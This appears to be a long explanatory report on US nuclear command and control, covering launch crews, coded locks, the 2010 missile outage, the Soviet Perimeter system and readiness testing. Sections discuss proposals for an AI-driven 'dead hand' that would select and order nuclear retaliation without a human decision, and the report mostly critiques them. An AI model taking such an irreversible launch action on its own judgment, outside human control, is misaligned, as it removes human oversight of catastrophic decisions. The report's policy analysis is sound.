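Published accounts differ on which center sends the order. Knight-Boyle says the Pentagon's center does. The Congressional Research Service says the President sends the order to both the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM implements it. Cortino and Murphy say STRATCOM's center provides the messages to silos, bombers and submarines. All three accounts could be describing parts of one arrangement, since a system built to survive an attack needs more than one place that can send an order.

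### The automated relay

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is one of the networks that carry these messages. It links command centers with the nuclear forces and grew out of a system that Strategic Air Command (SAC) began operating on January 1, 1968. The original used IBM computers, which SAC began to replace with Honeywell machines in 1975.

In February 1987 Strategic Air Command declared a new digital network ready for initial use. The network eventually linked 135 locations and, for the first time, let headquarters and the ICBM launch control centers send written messages to each other. STRATCOM inherited the system in the 1990s.

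SACCS briefly drew public attention in 2016, when GAO listed it among the federal government's oldest computer systems. It still ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Pentagon planned to update the storage and terminals by the end of fiscal year 2017. The Air Force finished replacing the disks with solid-state storage in 2019.

Knight-Boyle writes that the older parts of NC3 were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they had no connection to the internet, and that modernization will increase the risk. But to maintain the old equipment, technicians have to keep finding parts and skills that the rest of the world abandoned decades ago. The age of the floppy disks alone is little evidence of whether the network was safe, even though they looked alarming in headlines.

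The word "automated" in the system's name describes how messages travel. A person must still issue the message, and a crew must authenticate it and act on it. If the relay fails, the order may arrive late or not at all, so messages can also travel by telephone line, satellite and radio. Submarines can receive very low frequency radio, which penetrates some way into seawater.

Authentication also makes a random fault in transit more likely to stop a real launch order than to create a false one. In June 1980 a failing chip turned zeros into twos, and the command posts' displays showed the result as a count of incoming missiles. A similar fault in a launch order should produce a message that fails the crew's authentication check.

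### What the crews do

A squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles has five underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two officers. Each crew normally looks after ten missiles. When an order arrives, the officers take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the order. If they match, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, and the launch computer assigns the targets. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean.

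The officers then use the codes in the message to unlock the missiles and turn their launch keys together at the set time. Knight-Boyle describes this as one vote, and a launch needs votes from two of the five crews. Four of the ten officers can therefore launch the squadron's missiles, even if the other six refuse. The rule serves both kinds of control because it prevents one pair of officers from launching on their own and allows a valid order to go through after an attack has destroyed some of the centers.

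Entering a plan number is quick and leaves little room for typing errors, but the crew rely on work that planners did long before. Two officers can check that they have entered the right number, but they cannot check whether the plan's targets are the right ones.

Submarines and bombers have different procedures. The table combines Knight-Boyle's account with *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters.

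| Force | Who must act | Code from outside | After launch or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | Two officers in each center, with votes from two centers | Needed to launch | The missile flies to its assigned target and nobody can recall it |
| Submarine missiles | Reportedly four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers | Needed to launch | The missile flies to its assigned target and nobody can recall it |
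| Bomber weapons | The bomber's crew; the two-person rule covers any access to the weapons | Needed for the circuit that prepares the weapon for arming | The crew can turn back before releasing a weapon, but cannot recall a released bomb |

ICBMs could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive an order. Adding a minute to send the message gives a total of three minutes, the minimum that Marsh allowed in 1985. Submarine missiles would take about 15 minutes to be ready, but the delay matters less because the submarines are hidden.

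The two-person rule applies beyond launch. The Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized action. A 2013 Air Force instruction, excerpted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, states that the purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act".

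The rule still depends on two alert and trustworthy people. The Pentagon screens them with background investigations, medical evaluations and interviews, and keeps checking them afterward. But missile officers work 24-hour shifts in which very little happens. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) reports that the Air Force disciplined four of them in 2013 for opening the blast door of a launch center while a crewmate slept. A sleeping officer cannot notice a colleague's mistake, even if two people are officially on duty.

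### Locks, signals and steps that need nobody

Coded locks back up the rules with a physical barrier. A Permissive Action Link (PAL) keeps a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. Other coded controls are part of the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a Code Enable System for bombs and cruise missiles, and a Positive Enable System that requires a code before an ICBM can launch. Under the manual, the requirement for positive control is the same in wartime. Equipment may have changed since 1996, but the current handbook still describes outside codes for all three forces.

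The Air Force had installed coded controls on its bombers and strategic missiles by 1977. The Navy relied for longer on keys, procedures and the participation of much of a submarine's crew. When a code must come from outside, the command center can physically prevent a launch by withholding it. Without such a code, the main barrier to an unauthorized launch is that too many people would have to cooperate.

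Inside the warhead, switches called stronglinks isolate the parts that could set off a nuclear explosion from stray electricity. One of these switches unlocks only when it receives a specific pattern of long and short pulses that indicates human intent. Designers may not store that pattern in the weapon, so a person must enter it. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce the pattern, and a wrong pattern makes the switch lock in its safe position.

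A second stronglink usually responds to the weapon's flight. The weapon cannot arm unless sensors detect the conditions that a warhead should experience on its way to a target, such as the acceleration of a missile. The weapon also cannot detonate without parts called weaklinks, which are designed to fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do. The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion under normal conditions to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

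Some weapons also have systems that can disable them. If an active protection system senses that someone is tampering with critical parts, it damages or destroys those parts without waiting for a human decision. A command disablement system also disables the weapon, but a person has to start it.

The automatic protection disables the weapon without waiting for the people guarding it to approve, and with good reason. Disabling the weapon keeps a thief from using it, and waiting for approval could give the thief time to succeed. The drawback is that a sensor error would leave the military without a usable weapon. Before a launch, the weapon's own automatic functions can keep it safe or ruin it, but they cannot start a nuclear attack.

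After launch, a missile guides itself, the warhead's sensors confirm the flight, and the weapon arms and detonates without further human action. Crews cannot disarm it in flight, so the last human decision comes before the missile leaves its silo or submarine.

### Launching from an aircraft

The United States has had an Airborne Launch Control System since the 1960s in case an attack destroys the launch control centers but leaves some missiles intact in their silos. Its equipment now flies on the E-6B, whose crew can send launch commands to Minuteman missiles by radio.

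If missiles lose contact with their ground crews, they can become open to commands from the aircraft. Equipment makes this change automatically because the people who would otherwise approve it may be dead. The missiles still launch only if the aircrew receive a valid order and act on it. An automatic retaliation system would instead use the loss of contact as a trigger for launch.

The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft and ICBM Nuclear Operations* (2018) applies the same nuclear surety standards to the airborne backup system as to the rest of the nuclear force. Surety means the rules and designs that keep weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. A 2021 change to the instruction also required the Air Force's major commands to nominate and train enough generals to serve as airborne emergency action officers.

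A second way to reach the missiles makes it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but the Air Force has to guard the aircraft, its crew and its codes as carefully as it guards the underground centers.

Cortino and Murphy report that the Air Force is upgrading the airborne launch system so that it will also work with Sentinel, the planned successor to Minuteman III. The Navy expects to start replacing the E-6B with the E-130J in the late 2020s. It is designing the new plane to serve submarines, so the Air Force will presumably need another aircraft to carry its ICBM launch equipment.

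### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, the five launch control centers of one squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with their 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. Those missiles were one-ninth of the country's ICBMs.

The centers constantly send the missiles electronic queries to check their condition, and must take turns doing so. One center "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine likened the resulting jam to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews saw error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

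The crews traced the problem and switched control of all 50 missiles to a single center. All but one of the centers soon rejoined the network, and technicians kept the last one offline to study it. Security teams carrying cameras meanwhile spent several hours visiting all 50 silos to check that nobody had broken in. Like the calls to sensor sites in 1979 and 1980, these visits provided evidence that did not pass through the faulty equipment.

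President Obama, the defense secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs learned of the outage. The Air Force, the Joint Staff and STRATCOM began an in-depth review, as Scully reported in National Journal that week.

Investigators found the cause within weeks. A technician had replaced a circuit card in one of the computers, and the new card sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position. Burns quotes their report of November 15: "This scenario sounded very familiar." The same problem had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after changing any of them. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 outage.

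Officials and critics disagreed about how serious the outage was. The Air Force's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the squadron's wartime capability was "never significantly affected", while Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying it was "never affected". Officials said that backup systems, including the airborne launch center, could have fired the missiles. They did not activate them because the country was not on high alert. The outage therefore provides no direct evidence of how well the backups would have worked that day, though it gives no reason to think they would have failed.

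John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, called the outage "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He had lost contact with an individual missile only three or four times in about 300 shifts. Failures that rare would almost never affect 50 missiles at once by chance. This happened in Wyoming because a fault in one part jammed a network that all the missiles shared. Noonan's concern about reliability is well founded, even if the officials were right that the backups were ready.

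The officials' claim that there had been no danger of an unauthorized launch was better supported. A communications failure does not produce a valid code or make two officers turn their keys. Negative control held throughout, but positive control was in doubt because a real order that morning would have depended on the backups or on how fast the crews could restore the network.

### An authentic order can still be a mistake

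Codes, keys and the two-person rule help establish that an order came from the President, but not that the President had a good reason to give it. Knight-Boyle points out that launch crews would have effectively no information about why an order was issued or whether an attack was under way. They would also have no basis for judging whether the order was legal. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told the Senate in 2017 that crews presume an order arriving through the chain of command is lawful.

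The designers did not let crews pause to investigate because the President could then not count on them to carry out a valid order, and officers in a bunker would have few ways to investigate anyway. As a result, the safeguards on launching do not protect against a false warning that the President believes.

Suppose the test data of November 1979 had convinced everyone and the President had ordered a launch. The card would have confirmed the President's identity, the EAM would have passed its checks, and the crews would have turned their keys as trained. Every safeguard between the President and the missiles would have worked, and the United States would have started a nuclear war in response to a simulated attack. A faster and more reliable relay would only have made that outcome more certain.

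Any challenge would have to come earlier, mainly from the senior officers at the command center and from STRATCOM's commander, who can see the warning data. Military law requires them to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to outright refusal.

General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that if a President had called for a strike with no crisis under way, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. He would also have asked his own operations center, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?"

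Those questions could work well against an impulsive order on a quiet day, when there would be time to bring in other officials and nobody would have a ready answer. They would be much weaker during a false alarm. The warning itself would seem like an answer to Kehler's question, and the officers asking it might be looking at the same false data as the President's advisers.

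## Whether retaliation should ever be automatic

An attack that killed the President and the likely successors, or cut them off from the forces, could leave working missiles with nobody to order their use. An enemy who expected this might be more willing to strike first. An automatic retaliation system is supposed to remove that incentive. It launches nuclear weapons when its sensors detect preset conditions, without anyone deciding to launch at that moment.

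People would still have to build the system, choose the conditions and switch it on. After that, they would at best be on the loop, so the launch would go ahead if nobody intervened.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known example, the Soviet system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, was apparently not fully automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call it semi-autonomous. Their description and other published accounts suggest that it worked like this:

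1. A senior official switched the system on, generally at a time of tension, and it then waited, according to Gizmodo.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.
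5. On an order, command missiles would fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving ICBMs, which could launch even if their own crews were dead. This step comes from Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the decision to launch. The missiles would have stayed in their silos if the official in the bunker did nothing, so he was in the loop. But he would have had very little information, and the decision would have passed to him because nobody senior was answering.

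Accounts differ on who was in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 article in Wired, describes a single man with a launch button. Beudot describes three duty officers and says the system entered service in 1985. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) omits any official, so in its version the loss of contact leads straight to the launch of the command missiles. Wired relied partly on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, and details from interviews like his are hard to check.

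It is also uncertain whether Perimeter still works. A general who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s has described it as improved and functioning, while Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form. In a 2026 report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia said that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in nuclear weapons matters. That statement would be true of a system with an officer in a bunker, but Russia could also make it about a system in which people decide only whether to switch it on.

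In a Wired passage reprinted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another source said that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This is the best argument for such a system, and it depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter reportedly waited for nuclear explosions, so a false missile track alone would not have set it off.

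### What the United States built instead

The United States has no automatic retaliation system, as far as official statements and specialists' accounts show. In May 2026 the government repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision-making. That alone would not rule out an automatic system, since Perimeter worked without modern AI. But Americans who want such a system also write as though their country lacks one, and they would have good reason to mention it if it existed.

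Lowther and McGiffin report one narrow precedent. Early B-52 bombers carried a system, informally called the dead man's switch, that would detonate the plane's nuclear weapons below a preset altitude if enemy defenses had incapacitated the crew. It applied to a bomber already on a mission and could not have started a retaliatory strike.

For the larger problem of surviving a first strike, the United States has relied on backups for its people and equipment.

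| What an attack might destroy | American backup | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters on the ground | Command posts in aircraft | Staff on board pass on a valid order |
| Missiles and bombers at known bases | Submarines hidden at sea | The crew authenticate the order and carry it out |
| The President | A legal line of successors | The successor decides |
| Ground communications | Until 1991, rockets carrying radio transmitters | Staff load the order and launch the rocket |

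Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990, with a battle staff that could take over if its headquarters was destroyed. Airborne launch control also allowed the ICBMs to be fired from the air. The emergency rockets resembled Perimeter's command missiles, since both would broadcast orders from high above the ground. But the American rockets carried an order that someone had already given, and the loss of contact with Washington would not have launched them.

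These backups have a gap. Submarines can survive for weeks after an attack, but they still need an order, and the person now entitled to give it may be a cabinet member whom nobody can find. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, records that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority, which partly closed this gap. Delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war, but each of them can at least doubt a report of an attack.

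### The case for an American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists argued that these arrangements might soon be too slow. The argument of Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the United States will detect a nuclear attack and answer it.
2. To answer, the country must detect the attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using a system designed when Soviet missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive from land or 15 from a submarine.
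3. New weapons leave less time. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles may escape detection for much of their flight.
4. The President may therefore be unable to finish all three steps before the attack disables the command system.
5. The other remedies all have serious drawbacks.
6. The United States may therefore need a system in which the President chooses responses in advance, and AI detects the attack, selects the matching response and orders it.

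Under the fifth step, Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and retaliate later, for example by putting ICBMs on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths first. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could put its own fast weapons near its adversaries' borders, hoping to frighten them into arms control.

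They were less committed to AI than their title suggests. They wrote that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that they mainly wanted officials to face the problem, whatever remedy they chose.

### Whether automation would buy useful time

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so leaders would have more time. A nuclear-powered torpedo might destroy a port but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have for decades been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. O'Brien thinks Russia designed the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defenses.

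He is mostly persuasive, though he overstates the advantage of slower glide vehicles. A satellite should detect the rocket that launches one, so the first warning would come just as early as for a ballistic missile. But the vehicle then flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars would detect it later, and confirmation by a second kind of sensor might take longer.

The six-minute figure also describes a special case. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 1.5 kilometers a second at high altitude, so in six minutes it would travel

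1.5 km/s × 360 s = 540 km

The ship, submarine or aircraft that fired it would have to come within about 340 miles of the target. The danger is real, but it has existed for about as long as missile submarines have. Marsh estimated in 1985 that a ballistic missile fired from a submarine 500 miles offshore would leave the President no time to decide before impact.

Automation can shorten the time between a detection and an order, but it cannot react to a missile that the sensors have missed. If a stealthy missile remained undetected until it exploded, an automatic system that relied on early warning could not respond before the explosion any more than a President could. It could still retaliate afterward, but retaliation would no longer be urgent because the submarines would still be available hours later.

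O'Brien's main point is that some ballistic missile submarines are always at sea, so an enemy who destroyed every silo and bomber base would still face retaliation. The United States therefore does not need to launch within minutes to deter an attack. This argument addresses the fear of losing the weapons better than the fear of losing everyone who can order their use. To address the second fear, he suggests mobile command posts, spare communications and aerial refueling for the next Air Force One, so a President could stay in the air longer.

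He also mentions the British "Letter of Last Resort", sealed instructions that the prime minister leaves on each submarine in case the government is destroyed. US submarine crews need a code from outside to launch, so a letter would be useless unless the code was on board too, and keeping it there would remove a barrier to an unauthorized launch.

### False alarms without anyone to doubt them

A false warning is far more dangerous if it can trigger a launch without a human decision. An automatic system connected to NORAD's computer in November 1979 would have received the same false attack data as the officers. Unless it could also check the sensors directly, it could have launched missiles while working as designed.

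The Soviet Union had a similar scare in September 1983, when its warning system reported several American ICBMs. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because the number of missiles seemed suspiciously low and the early warning radars had not picked them up, according to Depp and Scharre in War on the Rocks. Software could make both checks, so the episode does not prove that a machine would have launched. But a programmer has to think of each check beforehand, while Petrov could notice something odd that nobody had listed.

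In their 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a safeguard against such errors. Several algorithms of different design would examine the same data, and the result would go forward only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compared the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

This would work well against errors peculiar to one algorithm. If each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one day in a billion. But if false data realistic enough to trigger all three reach them on one day in 10,000, they will all report a false attack about once every 27 years, however different their designs. And if the algorithms disagreed during a fast attack, the person asked to decide would face the same shortage of time that the system was meant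 to overcome.

O'Brien expects sensor data to get worse in a crisis. An enemy may feed false information to the sensors, and conventional fighting may destroy satellites and communications that also serve the nuclear forces. Software could launch by mistake if it treated missing data as a sign of attack, or fail to respond to a real attack if it ignored the gap. Human staff would struggle as well, but they could wait or ask someone else.

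Machine learning also requires training data. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged in 2019 that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that nuclear war offers no such practice. They later replied that the warning system already collects abundant data for narrow tasks, such as recognizing a missile's heat. Their reply is fair for recognizing rockets, but not for recognizing the start of a nuclear war or choosing a response.

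Engineers could use simulated attacks instead, but a simulation reflects its makers' beliefs about the enemy. *Out of the Loop Again* describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

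### The 2024 version and the military's answer

Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal gives the President a larger role. Soon after an election, the new President would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the President which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the response and authorize it itself. A President could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy so.

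They say that this design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, which is true in manual mode. In automatic mode, the President has decided in advance how to respond to a certain attack, but the software decides whether that attack is happening and which scenario it resembles. Those judgments went wrong on NORAD's screens in 1979. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the original proposal as giving AI control of the launch button, which is blunt but close to what automatic mode would do.

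The most useful part of the plan does not need automation. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and so would face the decision without having practiced it. A president could rehearse with advisers and record some preferences without connecting those preferences to a launch system.

Military leaders have rejected automatic launch, although they were discussing AI in general, not this proposal. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. TWZ reported similar assurances from him and Gebara.

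Some civilian specialists leave more room for automation once a nuclear war has begun. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, insists that a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects people to delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to AI. Retaliation doesn't clearly fit either category, because it would be the first American use of a nuclear weapon but not the first use in the war. McGuire's rule excludes a dead hand only if "initial decision" covers retaliation.

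### Testing whether automation makes threats more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether a country could use automation not just for defense but also to get its way in a crisis it had started. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A leader who hands the decision to a machine may seem less able to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

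Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

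Each member of the public read one of these versions. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were few of them. The first public survey stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision, and the later two omitted that sentence. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
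|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

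In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August commentary on the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". Among the MPs, 9 points is a net shift of ten or eleven people. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

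Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. In *Out of the Loop Again*, they put that chance at 34.3 percent after a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, 38.5 percent after an explicit threat under human control, and 39.1 percent after an automated one.

The experiments also made the automated threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because participants learned that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing software that an enemy could study for weaknesses. It would also have a reason to bluff, because a false claim might bring the benefit of automation without the risk.

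### A believable threat can still be a bad policy

The surveys give some support to the idea that an automated threat can influence people, but they do not show that an American dead hand would deter a nuclear attack. The scenario involved a Russian invasion and a threat to answer conventional weapons with nuclear ones. Britain was deciding whether to help an ally, which is very different from deciding whether to launch a first strike.

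Committing to an automatic launch makes a threat more convincing, but the outcome is much worse if the threat fails. In the first survey, 42 to 47 percent of participants still supported defying Russia. If NATO did so, a leader who had been bluffing could decide not to launch, but a machine with no override would launch anyway.

A rough calculation shows how reliable an automatic system would need to be. Suppose that in some crisis there is a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, and that switching to automatic mode reduces it by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. The benefit is

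1% − 0.9% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

If the chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis is higher than 1 in 1,000, the system makes nuclear war more likely. These numbers are invented, and a stronger deterrent effect would justify more risk. But engineers would have to show that the error rate was below a limit like this without ever having seen a real attack. False attacks appeared on screens at American command posts on three days between November 1979 and June 1980.

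Schwartz and Horowitz also write that their results do "not at all suggest" that states should adopt automatic launch, and they advise NATO countries to avoid it because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which would give those states less reason to automate retaliation.

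## Measuring whether the system is ready

The case against automatic retaliation depends partly on whether people and their backups could still get an order to the forces. STRATCOM cannot rehearse a nuclear war, so it collects automatic reports on the equipment every day and tests parts of the launch process one at a time.

The everyday record has been very good. General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators in February 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, according to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*. He also admitted, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." Engineers had built the system about 50 years earlier along many different paths, and it would need replacing in about a decade.

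Hyten's record covers 27 months without a nuclear attack, so it is evidence only about peacetime. His admission also matters for the replacement, because if nobody knows which old parts made the system so reliable, engineers could remove one of them without realizing it.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, finds the same puzzle in a remark by General Kevin Chilton, who led STRATCOM until 2011. Chilton said in 2023 that he did not have enough current information to judge how robust the system was. By then he had been out of the job for 12 years, so he may only have meant that he no longer saw the data.

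### From a status query to a full exercise

The simplest check is automatic. Launch control centers query their missiles electronically, and STRATCOM's software tracks the wider force. When missiles stop replying, people take over. U.S. Air Force safety rules from the 1990s required a two-person team to guard a loaded silo continuously if crews could not monitor its status remotely. Those rules are old, but the Air Force also sent security teams to the silos when 50 missiles dropped out of contact in 2010.

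A normal status reply shows that a missile's electronics are responding, but not that the missile would launch. The tests in the table check more than this. The details of the first four come from Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), an instruction on testing the Minuteman force.

| Test | How often | What happens | What it leaves out |
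|---|---|---|---|
| Remote missile check | Monthly in each squadron | Crews send commands and queries to missiles in their silos and record the replies | Missiles already off alert, and the launch itself |
| Airborne radio test | At least twice a month at each missile wing | An E-6B aircraft contacts the silos and launch centers by radio | Enemy jamming and attack |
| Simulated launch | Usually twice a year, covering 12 silos in all | Crews go through a launch up to the signal that would ignite the first stage | Ignition and flight |
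| Electromagnetic pulse test | Yearly | Contractors test whether selected sites could withstand the pulse from a nuclear explosion | The other effects of an attack |
| Test flight | Planned years ahead | Crews launch an unarmed missile from California | A launch from the missile's own silo |
| Global Thunder | Yearly | STRATCOM's forces and command posts practice together | A real attack |

In the monthly check, technical staff examine any odd reply and decide whether the fault would have prevented a launch. They score the missile on its first reply, even if a later step fixes the problem. But the check skips missiles that are already off alert, so a squadron could pass every check while some of its missiles were out of service.

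A simulated launch typically involves two launch centers and six silos. Technicians electrically isolate them from the rest of the squadron, and STRATCOM arranges for an exercise Emergency Action Message (EAM). Afterward, the technicians remove the test equipment and restore the operational codes, and inspectors check each site before its missile returns to alert. These precautions matter because a test can create a hazard. In 1979, simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live screens.

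Twelve silos a year is a small sample. Suppose that one silo in 20 had a hidden fault that would stop a launch. If the Air Force picked silos at random, the chance that a whole year of simulated launches would miss the fault is

0.95^12 ≈ 54%

Over five years and 60 silos, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5 percent, but by then it might have been there for years. The monthly checks cover far more missiles and could catch some faults sooner, but not a fault that appears only in the last steps before ignition.

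Scoring rules also affect the results. During a simulated launch, a fault that would prevent a real launch normally counts as a failure. Air Force Global Strike Command makes an exception for one piece of radio equipment, whose failures count as "successful with anomaly". This may be because a missile can still receive commands through its ground cables. However, someone who saw only the success rate would not learn that a radio had failed.

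### Test flights and Global Thunder

STRATCOM set its own testing requirements in Instruction 526-01, issued in June 2020. It withheld most of the instruction from the released version, including the number of tests required. That version, which the Nautilus Institute published in 2025, is titled *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*. The abstract of Hayes's analysis instead calls it "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations", the title of the 2011 warning instruction.

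Where feasible, STRATCOM wants every test flight to begin with an exercise EAM. The crew must then receive and check the message before launching, so one test covers both the order and the missile. If that is not practical, the services may divide the mission into phases and score each one separately. Hayes worries that results combined this way could be unrealistic. A phased test can miss a fault in the connection between two phases. In June 1980, for example, the sensors worked and NORAD's results were correct, but a chip in the device that sent them onward was failing.

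The first flights of a new weapon give planners an estimate of its reliability and accuracy. Later flights are meant to detect any decline in performance since the previous year, which is harder with fewer flights. A service that cannot run enough tests has to ask STRATCOM for a waiver, describe the risk and estimate how large a decline it could still detect.

The Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III on May 20, 2026, in a test called GT 256, according to U.S. Strategic Command (2026). GT stands for Glory Trip, the name for Minuteman test flights, not Global Thunder. MilitaryLeak's *US Global Strike Command Launches LGM-30 Minuteman III ICBM Test* (2026) reported that engineers tracked the missile's propulsion, guidance and reentry, and that STRATCOM was among the agencies that received the data.

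These flights are likely to become harder to arrange. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), the general who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators that the assemblies needed for test launches would become scarce and that the California launch sites, in use for more than 50 years, needed major repairs. Tests of Minuteman's successor, Sentinel, will compete for the same range. Exchange Monitor's *Sentinel delays keep pressure on aging Minuteman III, STRATCOM says* reports that Admiral Correll, STRATCOM's commander, was asked in Congress about the limited supply of test equipment for Sentinel and stressed the need to balance testing against the demands of an aging missile.

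Global Thunder involves more of the system than any single test. *Global Strike Airmen strengthen strategic readiness during Global Thunder 26* (Tate, 2025) describes it as STRATCOM's annual field training and command and control exercise. The 2025 exercise included bomber and missile units at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. The latest began on October 22, 2026, and used E-6B command aircraft and B-52 bombers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* (2026).

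An exercise on this scale can reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as two headquarters each expecting the other to send a message. Published accounts describe who took part and what they practiced, but not how many messages arrived late or how many crews made mistakes, so they are better evidence that STRATCOM rehearses than that the rehearsals go well.

### What 98 percent and 99 percent measure

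Davis told the Senate in April 2026 that Minuteman III had a 98 percent "mission capable" rate. Such a rate measures how much of the force is fit for duty. In a squadron of 50 missiles, an average of one would be unavailable. The rate does not measure a missile's chance of hitting its target, because a missile that appears healthy in its silo can still fail in flight. Davis also listed 410 risks from aging parts that could affect the missiles' availability, so the rate may not hold in later years.

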